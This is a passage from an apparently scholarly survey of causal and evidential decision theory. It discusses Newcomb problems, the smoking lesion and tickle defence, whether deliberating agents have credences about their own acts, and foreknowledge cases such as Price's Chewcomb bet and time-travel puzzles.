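The objectivist can reply that nothing explains why choice should follow causes, and that no explanation is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Explanations have to stop somewhere, and this looks like a sensible place to stop, because it would be odd to ask why someone who wants a result should choose what produces it.

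The evidentialist, like the two-boxer, has to stop explaining at a basic principle. She can't avoid this by borrowing from Lewis, who saw no great puzzle about why credences guide action. According to Price, Lewis thought that having certain credences is roughly being disposed to act as they recommend. But a two-boxer is disposed to act as if the million were equally probable whichever choice she makes, so by this standard those are her conditional credences. The evidentialist must say that they ought instead to follow the evidence that the act provides, and she can't get that "ought" from a definition of credence.

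The history of CDT also helps the objectivist. *Counterfactual Decision Theory is Causal Decision Theory* reviews the theories of Robert Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce. It finds that all except Skyrms's are explicitly about what would happen if the agent did one thing or another, and that Skyrms accepted a reformulation in those terms. An agent who follows these theories considers what would happen if she did A, and hardly anyone would question why she should care about that.

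But Smith and Jones both care about it. To defend opening both boxes, Smith needs a more specific principle, for example that people should choose based on what would happen if the past stayed the same. Especially for someone who has just saved thousands of pence by saying "Click!", that principle is much harder to accept as basic.

Mellor and Lewis had the same worry about chance. Mellor argued that an account of chance should include its connection with action from the start, because adding it later is very difficult. Lewis said he could see "dimly" how knowing about frequencies and symmetries might constrain what people believe, but not how knowing that two universals stand in some special relation could do so. A similar problem arises for definitions of causation. When an objectivist says that people should choose what *produces* good results, she seems to need no further argument. When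 she explains production by imagining worlds that match ours until a small miracle occurs, we can ask why anyone should choose on that basis. Her answer is therefore most convincing when she leaves "produce" undefined, but then she has no independent way to show that saying "Click!" doesn't produce an envelope without a bill.

### Letting ordinary cases fix what "cause" names

An objectivist can say that choice helped people identify causation without making it part of what causation is. People learned the word "gold" from ordinary samples, and chemists later found what those samples had in common. A chemist can now say that a yellow mineral isn't gold, even if it would fool a jeweller. Likewise, people may have first noticed causes because they were useful, as when people lit fires to heat iron. If these ordinary cases have some physical relation in common, "cause" names that relation wherever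 it occurs. This is close to Woodward's view of how people discovered causal relations.

This is a good reply to the dilemma. People wouldn't have picked out the causal relation if causes weren't normally a guide to choice, so the reply explains why they are. It also lets the objectivist decide whether saying "Click!" is a cause without first deciding whether it is rational. She only has to find out whether the word is related to the envelope as fires are to hot iron.

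The reply assumes that ordinary cases have a single physical relation in common. Fernandes gives a reason to doubt this that goes back to Bertrand Russell. If one of 26 billiard balls hits another and sets it moving, we cannot use Newton's laws to derive the second ball's motion from the first ball's alone. We also need to know about the other 24, because any of them might have got in the way. The laws also don't single out one ball's motion as the cause. Fernandes argues that the same is true of other serious candidates for a fundamental theory. Physicists have not found a fundamental relation between individual events that "cause" could name, whereas chemists did find that gold has a distinctive kind of atom.

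The objectivist can look for the relation at a higher level, where Albert and Loewer use the low-entropy past and Woodward uses interventions. She may find too many candidates there, such as a continuous process that leads from an earlier event to a later one, or the relation that holds when an act is evidence of a result for the person deciding whether to do it. Both fit the fire and the iron, but they give different results for "Click!", so she can't choose between them from the ordinary cases alone. Price's reversed agents could also start from their own ordinary cases and find a relation that points the other way. An objectivist may still have scientific reasons to prefer one candidate, just as chemists had reasons to classify gold by its atoms instead of its colour, and those reasons could well settle what "cause" means.

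It would not settle whether to pay the tuppence. Sailors might learn the word "north" from their compasses, so that for them it names the direction of the magnetic pole. In the waters they know, that is nearly the same as the direction of the geographic pole, so they can steer by it. If one of them sails into the Arctic, where the two directions differ greatly, and wants to reach the geographic pole, she can be sure which way is "north" and still have no reason to go that way. Price and Liu see something similar in the debate about chance. Since Lewis and Hall agreed about how to bet, they must have shared some standard of rational action that came before their theories of chance. Fernandes likewise thinks that people who explain causation through entropy must still show why the relation they pick out should matter to us.

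A two-boxer will object to the comparison with the sailor. The sailor who follows her compass ends up further from the pole than she would have on another course, but the man who keeps his tuppence is richer than he would have been if he had spoken, however many bills he gets. But this objection repeats Smith's reply to Jones, which depends on imagining that the past stays the same.

The objectivist's strongest position combines her two answers. She holds that ordinary cases fix which relation "cause" names, and that it is a basic principle that choice should follow that relation everywhere, even where people who ignore it end up richer. This position is consistent and sufficient for CDT. But she can't use the agency theory to support the principle in the disputed cases, because that theory favors causes only as things worth using, and the two sides dispute whether they are worth using in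 those cases.

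## Whether deliberation removes the evidence an act gives about its causes

CDT and EDT disagree about whether to smoke in the smoking gene case only because smokers carry the gene more often than non-smokers do. P(gene|smoke) is about 0.63 and P(gene|not smoke) is about 0.10. But suppose a smoker deciding whether to smoke ought to give the gene the same probability whichever act she considers. Conditioning on her act would then give her no evidence about its causes, and P(cancer|smoke) would equal P(cancer|do(smoke)). EDT would advise her to smoke, as CDT does, and we could advise her without deciding whether causation or rational choice is more fundamental.

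Philosophers who think deliberation has this effect have defended two claims. One is that a deliberating agent has no act credence, meaning no degree of belief that she will perform the act she is considering. The other is that her act is independent of its causes from her point of view, so that

P(gene|smoke) = P(gene|not smoke).

The two theories would agree only if the act were probabilistically independent of its causes. P(smoke) doesn't appear in the equation, so it isn't obvious that an agent's lack of credences about their own acts would help establish this independence.

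### Ramsey's contingency

Ramsey wrote in 1929 that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, draw attention to his claim in the same discussion that someone who deliberates asks what will result if she does a certain thing. In his view, she is not trying to discover whether she will do it, because she can make that true or false. Ramsey limited this to present acts. A person can wonder whether she will keep a resolution next month, but only by treating her future self as if it were somebody else.

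This supports the claim about act credences. But Ramsey added that it is "evidently possible" to have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. So a smoker could regard smoking as entirely up to her, have no opinion about whether she will do it, and still think that if she does, she probably has the gene.

Price derives independence from his stronger reading of Ramsey, on which free acts are independent of everything but their effects. He considers treating this independence as a basic fact about how free agents see themselves. Doing so would guarantee that a deliberator's probabilities match those in his random-allocation test. Hitchcock has similarly suggested that this independence may be a kind of fiction that we depend on when we regard ourselves as free. But a smoker who knows that she is relying on a fiction can ask why it should guide a decision that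 affects her health. The other arguments try to show that independence actually holds in her situation.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers call the oldest of these arguments the tickle defence, after the felt urge, or "tickle", to act. If a gene influences the choice to smoke by making people want to smoke, the smoker can notice that she wants to. Skyrms reported in 1980 that he had heard the argument from four people independently, among them Lewis and Jeffrey. Eells, Horwich and Price developed versions of it.

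Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people carry the gene, and that it affects smoking only through an urge to smoke, which 80% of carriers and 20% of others feel. Of the people who feel the urge, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. A population of 1,000 then looks like this.

| | Smokers | Carriers among them | Non-smokers | Carriers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge (380) | 342 | 216 (63%) | 38 | 24 (63%) |
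| Feel no urge (620) | 62 | 6 (10%) | 558 | 54 (10%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 404 | 222 (55%) | 596 | 78 (13%) |

In the bottom row, smoking looks like strong evidence of the gene. But someone who feels the urge belongs in the top row, and there

P(gene|urge, smoke) = P(gene|urge, not smoke) ≈ 0.63.

The urge screens off smoking from the gene. Knowing that she has the urge already raises her probability of having the gene, and abstaining doesn't lower it. Her probability of cancer is therefore about 0.334 whether or not she smokes. With the earlier utilities, V(smoke) is about −2.34 and V(not smoke) is about −3.34, so EDT recommends smoking.

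The defence does not depend on any claim about an agent's credences in her own acts. This smoker may be 90% confident that she will smoke, since 90% of people with her urge do. Her act is still evidentially independent of the gene because of what she knows about herself.

The defence fails if she doesn't know whether she has the urge. She then has to use the bottom row, where V(smoke) is about −1.97 and V(not smoke) about −1.09, so under EDT she should abstain. Lewis conceded that the tickle defence shows that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. When an agent lacks self-knowledge, Price blames her beliefs and not the rule she follows. But it is hard to see what is wrong with her beliefs here, because she has taken account of all the evidence she has and has never noticed the urge.

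A second failure affects even people who know their urges perfectly. Suppose the gene also makes it harder to resist the urge, so that 95% of carriers who feel it smoke, compared with 80% of non-carriers who feel it. Then

P(gene|urge, smoke) = 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.112) ≈ 0.67

P(gene|urge, not smoke) = 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.028) = 0.30.

Giving in to the urge is now evidence of the gene, beyond the evidence that the urge itself provides. A predictor can raise the same problem. If he foresees what people will do, and not just what they feel inclined to do, he will correctly predict the choice of someone who leans towards taking both boxes but changes her mind at the last moment. Her choice is then evidence about what is in the box even when her inclination is known.

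Horwich, whom Price quotes, accepts that we can stipulate cases in which no tickle screens off the cause from the act. He thinks these cases are as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem and that our intuitions about them have no authority. That may defend EDT against counterexamples, but it doesn't show that deliberation removes the evidence in those cases.

Eells tried to close the gap by giving the agent more self-knowledge. His agent needn't feel anything in particular, but she knows her own beliefs and desires and knows that she is rational, so her act gives her no further evidence about any cause that works through her reasons. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, discusses a difficulty that Skyrms found with this approach. An agent who knows her beliefs and desires, and knows that she will choose rationally, can work out what she is going to do. Her choice then has a probability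 of 1, which leaves no deliberation for the defence to apply to. If she has too little self-knowledge, however, her act is still evidence about its causes.

### Whether deliberators can predict their own acts

Some philosophers avoid Skyrms's difficulty by denying that a deliberating agent has any credence about what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. Isaac Levi's slogan for the thesis was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

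Spohn's best-known argument concerns bets. Suppose a woman would rather not smoke, and values not smoking at $5. Someone offers her a bet that costs $9 and pays $15 if she smokes. She takes the bet and smokes, because the net gain of $6 outweighs the $5. She would do the same if the bet cost $1 and paid $7. If the bets were on somebody else's smoking, she would take the first only if she thought it more than 60% likely, and the second only if she thought it more than about 14% likely. When she bets on her own smoking, only the net gain matters, so her betting doesn't show how likely she thought she was to smoke. On a theory that defines credences by betting behaviour, she had no such credence.

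Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that offering her the bet changes how likely she is to smoke. The bet is therefore a bad way to measure her earlier credence, but she may still have had one. He also objected that the argument would rule out credences about future acts, which supporters of the thesis generally allow. A bet on whether she will smoke next week gives her a reason to smoke next week, so by Spohn's reasoning she would have no credence about that either. Joyce agreed that act credences are hard to measure, but did not agree that they are incoherent.

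Levi had another argument, which doesn't rely on bets. If the agent is certain that she will choose rationally and sees that smoking is her best option, she must give abstaining a probability of zero. Levi held that an option she is certain she won't take is not open to her. Only the best options are then left, so the principle of choosing the best option never rules anything out. Levi wanted agents to be able to use principles of rational choice to criticise their own options, so he concluded that agents must not assign probabilities to those options.

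Joyce and Alan Hájek both deny that an agent's certainty that she will choose one option makes the others unavailable. In Hájek's example, someone who is certain that he will choose the red wine can still choose the white. Joyce adds that an agent controls her evidence about her own acts, because if she changed her mind, she would destroy the evidence that she was going to act as she had expected.

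Herrmann objects that this gives the agent a power she is certain she will never use, and that the power adds nothing to what she expects to happen. He thinks Levi is right about the end of deliberation, when she knows what she will do, but that until then she has ordinary credences about her acts. On his account, she sees smoking as under her control if learning things that make it more desirable also makes it more probable. He accepts that this is a weak kind of agency, in which she never chooses among options she still considers possible. The account lets her have credences about her acts, but it doesn't imply that her act is independent of the gene. Her probability of smoking could rise and fall with its desirability and still be higher if she is a carrier.

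### Questions that people answer by deciding

Liu and Price agree with the critics that whether an agent has act credences while she deliberates depends on what counts as a credence. If she carries a phone that predicts her choices from her past behaviour, for example, anyone who counts the phone as part of her can say that she has them. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price nevertheless defend a core of the thesis that doesn't depend on bets.

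When a woman is asked whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather, not her own mind. She might check a diary to learn what she believed last year, but she doesn't look for such evidence of what she believes now. Roy Edgley called this the transparency of one's own thinking. On Richard Moran's explanation, she treats the theoretical question of what she believes as the deliberative question of what to believe. He thinks the same holds for action. When she asks what she is about to do, she normally considers what there is most reason to do, and she knows what she will do because she has decided.

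Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house. Each morning the owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. After a week in which his predictions are wrong, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. He could consult his record of eating toast, but then he would be predicting his choice when the owner has asked him to make it.

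Hájek had pointed out that agents usually know more about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only the onlookers could have credences about them. Liu and Price answer that the agent has a special way of knowing what she will do, by deciding, and that this replaces prediction while she decides. In another of Hájek's cases, someone forms a credence about what an unnamed agent will choose and then discovers that he is that agent. Liu and Price likewise say that his credence lapses because he now has a choice to make.

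Hájek also objected that a gap in one credence creates gaps in others. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will be worried. Liu and Price accept this and compare it to ordinary thinking. Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she has found new evidence and is still working out what it shows. For now, she has no settled credence about whether he did it or whether he will strike again. The comparison makes the gaps seem less alarming, but Marple has a gap only because she thinks slowly. Liu and Price therefore rest their main claim on transparency and on the idea that an agent takes responsibility for what she decides.

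They also think the dispute with Joyce is largely about words. Joyce describes a growing intention to smoke as a growing belief that one will, while Ramsey would distinguish intentions from beliefs. Both deny that a deliberator should reach her view of what she will do by predicting it. Critics of the thesis about act credences, such as Rabinowicz and Ahmed, could agree without changing their views of Newcomb problems.

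### From a missing credence to missing evidence

Transparency concerns the question "Will I smoke?" To apply EDT, the smoker has to answer a different question, "If I smoke, do I have the gene?" She has to answer it from what is known about smokers and genes, as an onlooker would, rather than by deciding whether to smoke. Nothing in Moran's account prevents her from doing this while she deliberates.

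Ahmed's soft determinist may have no opinion about whether she will raise her hand and still be certain what each act would indicate about the distant past. V(A) depends only on conditional probabilities of this kind, so an evidentialist can stop assigning credences to her own acts and still take Bet 2.

A critic might say that P(gene|smoke) is by definition P(gene and smoke) divided by P(smoke), and so doesn't exist if P(smoke) doesn't. This would deprive EDT of the conditional probabilities it needs, but it wouldn't show that P(gene|smoke) equals P(gene|not smoke). Besides, many philosophers treat conditional probability as basic, not as defined by this ratio. Liu and Price list Ramsey, Price and D. H. Mellor among them, as well as Hájek, who opposes the thesis that deliberating agents have no credences about their own acts.

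There is one route from the first claim to the second, but it needs an extra premise. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(gene) = P(gene|smoke) P(smoke) + P(gene|not smoke) P(not smoke).

Take the original smoking example, and suppose that the agent has definite values for P(gene) and for both conditional probabilities. Then

0.30 = 0.632 P(smoke) + 0.097 (1 − P(smoke)),

which gives P(smoke) ≈ 0.38. Her other credences commit her to an act credence whether she wants one or not. The only way to keep all three definite without fixing P(smoke) is to make the two conditional probabilities equal, and then her act is independent of the gene.

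The extra premise is that the smoker keeps a definite credence in the gene while she deliberates. A causal decision theorist may insist on this, since CDT weights states by their unconditional probabilities, but an evidentialist can drop it. If Hájek's traveller may lack a credence about his wife's worry, the smoker may lack one about her gene. This is harder to accept, because the wife isn't worried yet, whereas the smoker has known all along that 30% of people carry the gene. Spohn held that leaving act probabilities out of a model makes the acts "exogenous", or uncaused within the model. That suits someone who already thinks deliberators should treat their acts as uncaused, but it gives an evidentialist no reason to think so.

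### Foreknowledge that an agent could falsify

Price's own argument uses the idea of bilking, or cheating, from the story of Death and the traveller. He takes the idea from Dummett. If the man who says "Click!" could look inside each envelope first, he could choose to speak only when he saw a bill, and the connection between the word and the post would no longer hold.

Price applies this to the causes of an act. Suppose a smoker believes that smoking is correlated with the gene, and that she could learn whether she has it before choosing. Once she knew, she could do the opposite of what people would expect from her genes. He concludes that a free agent can't, while deliberating, take her act to be correlated with anything she might in principle know before she decides. He prefers this argument to the tickle defence because it deals with every such cause at once, while the tickle defence needs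 a separate urge for each.

The argument works best against claims to know for certain what somebody will do. If a friend tells a woman that she is bound to smoke, she can abstain and prove him wrong. A statistical correlation is harder to disprove this way. One in five carriers in the original example doesn't smoke, so if a carrier reads her test result and abstains, her choice is consistent with the figures.

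What she could know also differs from what she does know. After a genetic test, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene, because she already knows whether she has it. But any evidence for a fact becomes redundant once the fact is known. The smile of a doctor holding a sealed letter may be evidence of good news, even though it would add nothing once the patient had read the letter. To show that smoking is no evidence for someone who has *not* taken the test, Price needs a reason, beyond the possibility of taking it, to think that the correlation also disappears among people who could have taken it but didn't.

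Price considers a correlation between an act and something that nobody could know in advance. Bilking is then impossible, and the correlation may survive deliberation. For the soft determinist, the state of the world in 10 million BC is presumably such a case. Price's definition counts the correlation as causal, so CDT and EDT agree here, but only because he has reclassified the evidence. An orthodox causal decision theorist will still recommend Bet 1.

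### Beliefs that make themselves true

Jenann Ismael offers a general explanation of why an agent has final authority about her own acts. Someone who says "I promise" makes it true that she promises. Wanting to say only what is true doesn't help her decide whether to say it, since it will be true if she does. Ismael thinks any system that represents its own activity will produce some self-fulfilling representations like this, and that decisions are among them. Evidence doesn't settle what the agent will do, which leaves room for deliberation to settle it. Price takes Ismael's account to explain Ramsey's contingency.

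Joyce draws on a similar idea from David Velleman to defend what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis, that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price point out that self-fulfilment can't be the whole explanation. If a coin has "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other, whatever the upper side reads after a toss will be true, but people can still have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Liu and Price think transparency completes the explanation, because an agent who is deciding has stopped trying to predict.

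Even with that addition, the explanation covers how she comes to know what she will do, but not what her act would be evidence of. A man who says "I resign" resigns by saying it, and no evidence about his habits could have made the decision for him, but his resignation may still be evidence to him of how unhappy he had been.

Another of Egan's cases, which Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, works through with numbers, makes the difference exact. An agent has a gun aimed at King Alfred, whose death would bring about a golden age. If she shoots and misses, he will have her tortured. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. The lesion affects 30% of people like her, and 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. Killing Alfred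 is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. CDT's first calculation favours shooting, since

U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

Joyce thinks the agent shouldn't act on this figure yet. Seeing that shooting looks better should make her more confident that she will shoot. That is evidence that she has the lesion, and hence that she will miss. She should go on adjusting her credences until recalculating no longer changes them, which happens when the lesion has a probability of 0.5 and both acts are worth 0.

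Joyce describes two ways of updating that would get her there. "Free" updating holds fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, and "constrained" updating holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot.

| | At the start | After free updating | After constrained updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(lesion) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(shoot) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P(lesion given shoot) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
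| P(lesion given refrain) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| P(shoot given lesion) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| P(shoot given no lesion) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The free updater reasons that she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. The constrained updater thinks she is like everyone else, so if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is still only 10%, however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce associates the first attitude with a libertarian view of free will and the second with the view that an act can be free and still have causes. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. For both updaters, shooting remains strong evidence of the lesion throughout deliberation.

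Evidential relevance is symmetric, so her act could be independent of the lesion only if she thought herself equally likely to shoot with or without it. The lesion would then keep its probability of 0.3 however strongly she leaned towards shooting, and CDT would imply that she should fire. Under Joyce's autonomy thesis she may ignore her evidence about what she will do, but he thinks that in this case she would also be neglecting evidence about whether the shot will hit.

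The case also counters another of Spohn's arguments, that act credences play no role in a decision. If King Alfred's would-be assassin had no act credences but kept the conditional probabilities in the first column, her credence in the lesion could be anything between 0.125 and 0.75. U(shoot) could then be anything between 7.5 and −5, so CDT would not determine whether she should shoot. The smoker and the two-boxer never face this problem, because one act is better for them by the same amount in every state. For the would-be assassin, the evidence her choice gives about its cause is relevant to what the choice will achieve, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to keep that evidence.

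## Choosing with evidence about the outcome

The would-be assassin's choice is evidence about a lesion she already has. An agent might also have evidence about what comes after her choice, such as a seer's report of how a coin will land. Seers may not exist, but people who trust them still have to make decisions, and the main decision theories differ on what those people should choose.

### A bet on a fair coin

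Price invented the "Chewcomb" problem (short for "chancy Newcomb problem"), in which an agent can bet for free on one toss of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Heads is obviously the better bet. But a seer she trusts then tells her that, although the coin is fair, it lands tails in 99% of the tosses she bets on and in about half of the others.

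| | Value by the chances | Value by the seer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.01 × $100 = $1 |
| Bet on tails | 0.5 × $50 = $25 | 0.99 × $50 = $49.50 |

Lewis's Principal Principle, that credences should normally match known chances, has an exact form. If C is a reasonable person's credence before she has any evidence, then

C(B | the chance of B is x, and E) = x,

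provided that E is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on B only by way of B's chance, as evidence about the coin's shape or its past tosses does. The seer's report isn't admissible. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to give heads a probability of one half on learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses.

Lewis therefore seems committed to betting on tails. Price asks whether Lewis can do that and remain a causal decision theorist. If the agent has to bet, the seer has told her that tails is 99% likely, and CDT recommends tails. If she may decline, the 99% is conditional on her betting, and Lewis said that CDT must not weight states by probabilities conditional on acts. Price thinks this leaves only the unconditional probability of one half, which favours heads. Lewis then has three options.

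| If she must bet | If she may decline | Difficulty for Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | He ignores inadmissible evidence, against his own policy |
| Tails | Heads | An option she has no reason to take reverses her preference between the other two |
| Tails | Tails | He uses probabilities conditional on acts, against his own version of CDT |

Lewis also had a version of his theory for chancy worlds, in which a dependency hypothesis specifies the chances that each act would produce. The only such hypothesis here is that the coin is fair whatever she does. But she still has to work out the value of betting on tails with a fair coin, and she can use either the chances or the seer's figure.

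Lewis said that he had no firm views about cases involving foreknowledge of chance events, and that he found them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price replies that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust CDT in that problem if it gives no answer in cases of foreknowledge.

The third option may be better than Price allows, however. If b is the agent's credence that she will bet, then her unconditional credence in tails is

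P(tails) = 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.49b.

According to CDT, tails is the better bet when this is more than two thirds, which is when b is more than about 0.34. Betting is free, so she should expect to bet, and CDT then recommends tails using only unconditional probabilities. This reply requires act credences, so Joyce can give it, but a causal decision theorist who agrees with Spohn and Levi cannot.

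A causal decision theorist can bet on tails and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the seer's coin determines whether the opaque box holds the million. However the coin lands, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads. Price noticed this difference and asked how to formulate CDT so that it follows the seer in the bet but not in Newcomb's problem. The calculation with b does that, as long as the agent assumes the coin would have landed the same way whatever she did. Chewcomb therefore counts against versions of CDT that rely only on chances or rule out act credences. It doesn't affect the case for two-boxing, and it isn't a problem for EDT or EviCausalism, which both recommend tails.

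### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, though some versions of CDT need correcting. He uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge of future events that those events themselves cause, as when an oracle sees them and reports back.

In his simplest case, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. An oracle says that it will land tails. If the agent works out what betting would achieve from the coin's chances, as Gallow thinks Lewis's version of CDT requires, the bet is worth

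0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25,

and she should accept a bet that she knows she will lose. Jack Spencer avoids this result by saying that the oracle's knowledge changes the chance of heads. Gallow would rather change how CDT determines what would happen. He uses an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems plainly true that she would have won if she had bet, and not just 50% likely, because her betting would have made no difference to the coin.

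Gallow therefore requires that anything causally independent of the choice stay the same when the agent considers a different act. Betting would then lose her $50, so according to CDT she should decline. This requirement creates a problem for Lewis, though. He explained causal dependence by what would have happened, so he can't also use causal independence to explain what would have happened. Someone who takes causation as basic can accept Gallow's requirement without this problem.

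The requirement doesn't help when the foreseen event does depend on the choice. In Gallow's next case, the agent must flip either a black coin, which has a two-thirds chance of heads, or a white one, which has a two-thirds chance of tails. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that whichever coin she flips will land tails.

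According to EDT, she should flip the white coin, because she is certain to lose $90 with the black one. CDT is less straightforward. If she flips the black coin, it lands tails, and she would have been $90 better off with the white one. If she flips the white coin, the oracle's report was about that coin, and the black one would have been a good bet, worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30 on average. With c as her credence that she will flip the black coin,

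U(black) = −90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c

U(white) = 0.

CDT recommends the white coin if c is more than 1/4 and the black coin if it is less. The advice changes as she becomes confident that she will follow it.

Gallow agrees that this is a defect in CDT, but points out that it is an old one. CDT gives the same kind of advice, without any oracle, to the traveller who has to meet Death in Aleppo or Damascus. Gallow also thinks that CDT is right about what each coin would achieve. The agent choosing a coin knows only that the one she actually flips will land tails. It doesn't follow that tails would come up whichever coin she flipped, because her choice affects how likely tails is.

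The same temptation arises in a case that Lewis discussed in a letter of 1982. A soldier can spend his savings on armour before a battle, and then learns from the future that he will survive. Gallow gives him a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. Surviving is worth 10 to him and keeping his savings is worth 1. If c is now his credence that he will buy the armour, then

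U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

U(don't buy) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

CDT recommends buying if c is more than 1/5, and keeping the money otherwise. Whichever he does, he can afterwards think that he chose well, because the armour probably saved his life if he bought it, and he survived anyway and kept his savings if he didn't. EDT recommends keeping the money whatever he expects to do, because he is certain to survive. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" which was rational, and he didn't think the appeal of keeping the money came only from evidentialist intuitions.

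EviCausalism gives the same advice as EDT, but it describes the armour oddly. The soldier's probability of surviving is 1 with or without the armour, so by Price's definition his survival doesn't causally depend on it. An onlooker who hasn't heard the news and sees the armour stop a spear will say that it saved him. Price can reply that the soldier and the onlooker are each right relative to what they know, but few people think that armour can become useless just because its owner learns from a crystal ball that he will live.

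### Intervening first and learning second

Hitchcock uses causal graphs to handle crystal balls and time travel. An orthodox causal decision theorist takes account of all her evidence and then works out what each act would bring about. Hitchcock reverses the order. The agent first supposes that she intervenes to do A, and then conditions on her foreknowledge F. She chooses the act with the highest value of

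Σ P(O|do(A),F) u(O).

The order matters only if her evidence concerns something that her act can affect. It matters in the case of Santa's gifts, in which an oracle says that the toy is in whichever gift the agent will put a sticker on. Before she hears this, the toy is equally likely to be in her gift or her sibling's. If she supposes that she puts the sticker on one of the gifts and then conditions on the oracle's report, she becomes certain that the toy is in that gift. So under Hitchcock's rule, as under EDT, she should put the sticker on her own gift. For Gallow, the sticker doesn't affect where the toy is, so she has no reason to prefer either gift.

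Hitchcock's rule looks better in a time-travel case of Egan's. An agent with a time machine can send fire engines back to just before the Library of Alexandria burned down, to save the whole library, or go back herself and steal one precious book. She knows from history that the library burned, but the book may have survived. Egan thinks she should steal the book.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fire engines would normally have a 90% chance of saving the whole library and would otherwise save nothing, and that an attempt to steal one book would succeed 80% of the time. The whole library is worth 1,000 to her and one book is worth 1. On these probabilities, sending the engines has an expected value of 900 and attempting the theft has an expected value of 0.8. But if she supposes that she sends the engines and then conditions on the fact that the library wasn't saved, only the 10% of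 cases in which they fail remain, so sending them is worth nothing. Attempting the theft is still worth 0.8, so she should steal the book.

Gallow concludes from these cases that Glymour and Meek misdiagnosed the dispute between EDT and CDT. Two people can agree that the agent's choice is an intervention and still disagree about where she should put the sticker. Once she has foreknowledge, they have to decide whether to judge her intervention by what it indicates or by what it would bring about.

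### Cutting off a thumb

Nikk Effingham argues that EDT and CDT converge in cases of time travel. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) examine his argument in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*. In one of his cases, from Daniel Nolan, a time traveller joins an archaeological dig, hoping to find a certain statue. A newspaper from the next day reports that a person with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and the traveller has a pair of hedge clippers. She values the statue more than a thumb. According to Effingham, she should cut off one of her thumbs, and a causal decision theorist should agree.

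Effingham's argument starts with a man who plans to travel back to 1930 and kill his own grandfather. The man is healthy, armed and determined, but nobody should bet on his success, because it is impossible. Something will go wrong, however unlikely. Effingham concludes that when people decide what to do, they should treat an impossible outcome as more remote than any possible one, even if the possible one requires an extraordinary coincidence. It follows that if someone tricked an enemy into attempting an impossible journey through time, some unlikely accident would stop the enemy. The accident would depend on the trick, so a causal decision theorist could play the trick to bring it about.

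Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this argument is about impossibility, not time travel, and that it doesn't apply to the thumb case. The traveller could cut off her thumb and then watch somebody else who had lost a thumb find the statue. To rule that out, she would have to hold fixed that everyone else keeps both thumbs, which, together with the newspaper report, already implies that she finds the statue. She could then be glad about the statue and sorry about the thumb, but have no reason to pick up the clippers.

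This is a good reply to Effingham, and on it CDT gives the same advice as in any Newcomb problem. The evidentialist can still recommend the clippers, because people in the traveller's position who have one thumb are more likely to be the person in the newspaper.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude more broadly that each side in a Newcomb problem acts rationally by its own standards and looks absurd by the other's, and that neither Price nor Effingham has shown that looking absurd is the same as being irrational. This describes the dispute over boxes well but is less convincing about the Chewcomb bet. Price's "mad-dog objectivist" bets on heads whatever the seer says. When the coin lands tails, he has to admit that he would have won $50 by betting on tails, so his choice looks bad by causal standards too.

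### Smoking and underweight babies

Hitchcock's method gives interventionists a way to use foreknowledge, but it doesn't always agree with CDT. In *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern (2021) shows this with several cases, including one from a real statistical puzzle. Underweight babies die less often if their mothers smoke, because smoking is one of several causes of low birthweight and some of the others are more dangerous. When the mother smokes, that may account for the baby's low weight, so a more dangerous cause is less likely than when she doesn't.

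Now suppose an oracle tells a woman early in pregnancy that her baby will be underweight. Should she take up smoking?

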